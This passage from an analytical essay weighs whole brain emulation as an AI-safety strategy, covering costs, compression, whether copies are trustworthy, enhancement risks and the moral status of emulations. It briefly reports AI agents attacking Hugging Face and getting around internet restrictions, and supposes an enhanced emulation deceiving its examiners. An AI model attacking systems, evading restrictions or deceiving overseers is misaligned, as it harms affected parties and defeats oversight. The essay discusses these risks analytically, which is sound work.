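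A copy of the best researcher in a field might be worth more than the $200 wage, since nobody can hire a second version of that person. But after AGI, a laboratory would also compare the copy with AI. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a current leading AI model. Even if future models needed 100 chips each, running one emulation would mean giving up 200 AIs that could do research.

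### What could make emulations cheaper

In his main text, Binder mentions deleting weak synapses as a way to reduce the cost further, but his appendix shows that the 20,000-chip figure already assumes they are deleted. He admits that nobody has tested this deletion on a detailed brain model. If every synapse matters, the cost doubles.

The estimate depends even more on how much biological detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the 2008 roadmap's range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ calculations a second for a human brain. About 15 H100s could do the arithmetic at the bottom of that range, but the top is beyond any foreseeable computer. A commenter on *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* scaled up from the hardware thought to run GPT-4 and estimated that one emulation would need 1.2 million older chips, costing $30 billion. That figure is the product of six guesses, so it mostly shows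 how uncertain such estimates are.

Chips with more memory would not lower the cost enough. Simulating five-compartment neurons at human speed would take the full computing power of at least 2,300 H100s, so an hour of thought would still cost at least $4,600. A simpler neuron model might need only a hundredth of that computing power, but it could leave out something important. Lower chip prices would also help, but matching the $200 wage would require a drop from $2 to five cents an hour, which would make AI cheaper too.

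Compression could make emulations much cheaper to run. Engineers would run the full emulation, record what it did, and train a smaller neural network to do the same. Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that about 10¹⁵ calculations a second would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities. An H100 GPU can do roughly that many when it runs an ordinary neural network. If a compressed emulation were that efficient, an hour of its thought might cost a few dollars.

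Binder thinks engineers could probably reproduce a person's next few seconds of behaviour this way. He is much less confident that they could reproduce how the person's beliefs would change over months, because the training data might have to include months or years of the emulation's life. At $8,000 an hour, one year of experience would cost about $70 million and take 73 days to generate. Training on the activity inside each brain region would supply far more information than training on behaviour alone, but it works only if the brain divides neatly into parts.

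Compression might also remove the reason for trusting the copy. A compressed emulation would be an imitation trained on examples, so it might behave differently from the person in new situations.

### Would a copied person be trustworthy?

The online post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* treats copying a person's mind as proof that a more capable mind can share the goals of a less capable one. Its author expects that a faster copy of themselves would still care about the same family, the same unsolved mathematics and humanity's survival. They think a typical emulation would care at least a little about the person it came from, and that near-perfect agreement between the two is possible for some people but not for everyone.

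Even an emulation that agreed perfectly with its original might not be safe for anyone else, so safety would depend on who was scanned. *3. Uploading*, part of an online series on AI and ethics, points out that uploaded people would not be aligned with humanity or with one another, because living people are not. One commenter on Dalrymple's plan expected volunteers for a fatal scan to be unusual and possibly dangerous fanatics. Others replied that sane people have accepted terrible odds to climb mountains or test aircraft, and that people who are already dying would have little to lose. Some decent people would probably volunteer, but a project that also wanted brilliant safety researchers would have few to choose from.

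The copying process might change the person too. Small errors in the learning rules could act like a drug, and Binder worries that the result might be someone "effectively drunk or insane". According to the uploading post, even a good copy would drift away from the original over time and would have to keep studying the original to stay in agreement with it. But the scan destroys the brain, so engineers could only compare the copy with recordings and tests made beforehand.

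An emulation would also live in conditions that no human has experienced. It might meet hundreds of copies of itself, or hear its colleagues speak at a fifth of their normal speed. The uploading post concedes that running a copy 10,000 times faster than everyone else could drive it mad. This is less of a worry at Binder's lower speeds, though they would also make emulated researchers less useful. The risk from copying is harder to dismiss, because any flaw in an emulation would also be in its copies.

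Binder thinks AI is easier to inspect, because researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person. That comparison holds for living people, but engineers could read every value in an emulation. A participant in the discussion of Dalrymple's plan argued that engineers could check whether an emulation's responses had the same causes as in a living brain, and that its failures would usually be "human, all too human". 80,000 Hours also suggests that emulations could be easier to understand than other AI. AI is still cheaper to test. A thousand one-hour tests of an emulation would cost $8 million, whereas a thousand tests of a language model might cost a few hundred dollars or less.

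Advocates of emulation can answer that years of inspection and testing have not made AI reliable. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, even though OpenAI could inspect its models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent later got around internet restrictions.

These incidents are a reason to trust AI less, but they are not evidence that a copied person would behave better, since nobody has ever tested one. They also create a problem for advocates, because AI would do much of the work of building a late emulation. If people can't trust the AI, they would have to check its work well enough to notice any mistakes or deliberate changes in the copy. Emulations are therefore most useful when people can trust AI to build them, or can verify what it builds, but can't trust it to make the decisions itself.

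### Enhancing a person into a superintelligence

A project might not need a workforce of copies if it could enhance a single emulated person. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes this possibility seriously. The approach is attractive because it starts with someone who already cares about people, so engineers only have to preserve human values rather than create them.

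Binder doubts that safely making an emulated person far more intelligent would be easier than aligning an AI. Small chemical changes alter people's personalities, and this would be a much larger change to a system nobody designed. Salamon compared the brain to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that changing one part affects many others. Engineers could make random changes to many copies and keep the most intelligent, but that would not select for kindness.

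The best reply is to enhance the emulation less. The uploading post argues that an emulation could safely write ordinary software tools, because it would understand how they worked. It could also run faster, up to the limits of the hardware, and an unmodified copy could help judge the result of each change. This seems much safer than rewriting the brain, but it might produce only a very productive person. The post predicts that emulations will fall further behind AI as computing power grows, so it argues for a pause on the more dangerous kinds of AI research.

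More ambitious enhancement would need many upgrades, and the small risks from each would add up. If each upgrade had a 1 per cent chance of damaging the person's values without anyone noticing, the chance of those values surviving 100 upgrades intact would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The later upgrades would also be the hardest to check, because by then the emulation might be clever enough to deceive its examiners. So the proposal does not avoid the problem of aligning a superintelligence, though it may offer a better starting point.

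### A specimen of human values

Researchers who only wanted to study human values would need just a few emulations, and would not have to trust them with any power. But Binder thinks the emulations would come too late to affect the main decisions about AGI, and that researchers already have cheaper sources. Language models have learned much about human morality from what people have written, and researchers can interview living people, whereas scanning would kill them. A single brain would not be representative either. Binder estimates that scanning one would cost about $4 billion at today's prices, so scanning 100 would cost about $400 billion unless prices fell. The uploading post goes further and argues that there are no "human values" for an AI to learn, only the values of particular people.

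One reply is that an AI can know what people value without caring about it, whereas an emulation would show how a brain turns values into action. But researchers might learn much of this from ordinary neuroscience before anyone finished an emulation. For this reason, Byrnes hopes to learn about human drives from brain maps.

A stronger argument for emulations once AGI exists is that researchers could restart one from exactly the same state. They could present two moral arguments to an emulated person, then restart the emulation and present them in the opposite order. If the person reached a different conclusion, researchers would know that the order had influenced it. They can't do this with a living person, who would remember the first attempt. A thousand repeats of a ten-hour discussion would cost about $80 million. The results could help a society that wanted an AI to act on people's considered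 judgements, but only if it had time to wait for them.

### An emulation may be able to suffer

The same accuracy that might give an emulation human values might also give it human feelings. If a person's neurons were replaced one at a time with electronic devices that sent exactly the same signals, the person would go on behaving normally and would never report feeling any different, even once the whole brain was electronic. This does not prove that their experience would survive, since a machine might produce the same reports without feeling anything. But assuming that an emulation could not suffer would be reckless, particularly if errors in the emulation left it confused or distressed.

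Bradley and Saad explore the problem with a story about Emma, an emulation that a company builds in 2080 during a long pause on more advanced AI. The company blends scans of thousands of volunteers and runs Emma through millions of years of subjective experience to make her stable and obedient. It tricks her into believing she has escaped, to see what she will do, and when she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory and alters her mind. It also routinely deletes entire copies of her. Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this treatment, including deception, brainwashing, exploitation and causing suffering.

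The company might plead self-defence, but it knowingly created the danger and deleted many copies before they could have harmed anyone. It might also make Emma's later life pleasant enough to outweigh the suffering. Bradley and Saad answer that a benefit does not generally cancel a wrong, and that pleasure for one copy can't compensate a deleted one. They do not claim that ethical treatment is impossible.

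A faithful copy of one willing person would probably need much less reshaping than Emma. The volunteer could also agree to the tests in advance, but it is unclear whether that agreement would bind a copy who changed their mind.

Some of the wrongs would be fairly cheap to avoid. At the cloud prices Binder uses, storing a paused two-petabyte copy for a month would cost about $40,000, as much as running it for five hours, so a project would rarely need to delete an emulation. Letting emulations sleep for eight hours in every 24 would raise the cost of a waking hour from $8,000 to $12,000. Deception is harder to avoid, because an emulation that knows it is being tested may behave well only for the test.

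The risk of abuse would also grow if emulations became cheap. A thief could make a stolen copy suffer, or duplicate it and make thousands of copies suffer. At first, running an emulation would take 20,000 chips, which most criminals could not afford but a hostile government could. Compression would eliminate most of that cost, so those criminals could afford it too.

These concerns weigh much more heavily against funding a human emulation than against funding a better microscope or a worm model. Bradley and Saad think advanced successors of today's AI models might deserve moral consideration too, so the concerns do not make ordinary AI the obvious alternative. A funder who wanted to keep human emulation possible could pay for work on consent, testing and legal protection before anyone scanned a person. That work would be useful even if the first digital minds were not emulations.

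### When a late emulation would still matter

Salamon suggested that after AGI, people might use an AI system they only partly controlled to build emulations, and the emulated people could then guide the development of more advanced AI. This would work only if governments or companies stopped improving AI long enough to finish the emulations and use them. Otherwise, AI would soon be far more capable than the emulated people who were supposed to guide it.

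Suppose a halt lasted five years and the first emulation was ready after two. At five times human speed, the emulated person would have 15 years of experience before the halt ended, at a cost of about $1 billion. A large team of living researchers could do far more for that money if they could divide the work. The emulation would be worth paying for only if the work had to happen in sequence and one mind had to follow it throughout, or if it required several copies of the same trusted person.

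The emulated person would also have to learn new things and keep the same values for all 15 years. An emulation with fixed connections could not do both. It might still help with short tasks, such as judging a proposal or looking for signs of deception in an AI's plan, if engineers restarted it from the same state each time. But living people could do most of these tasks, and during a halt of several years they would seldom need to do them five times faster.
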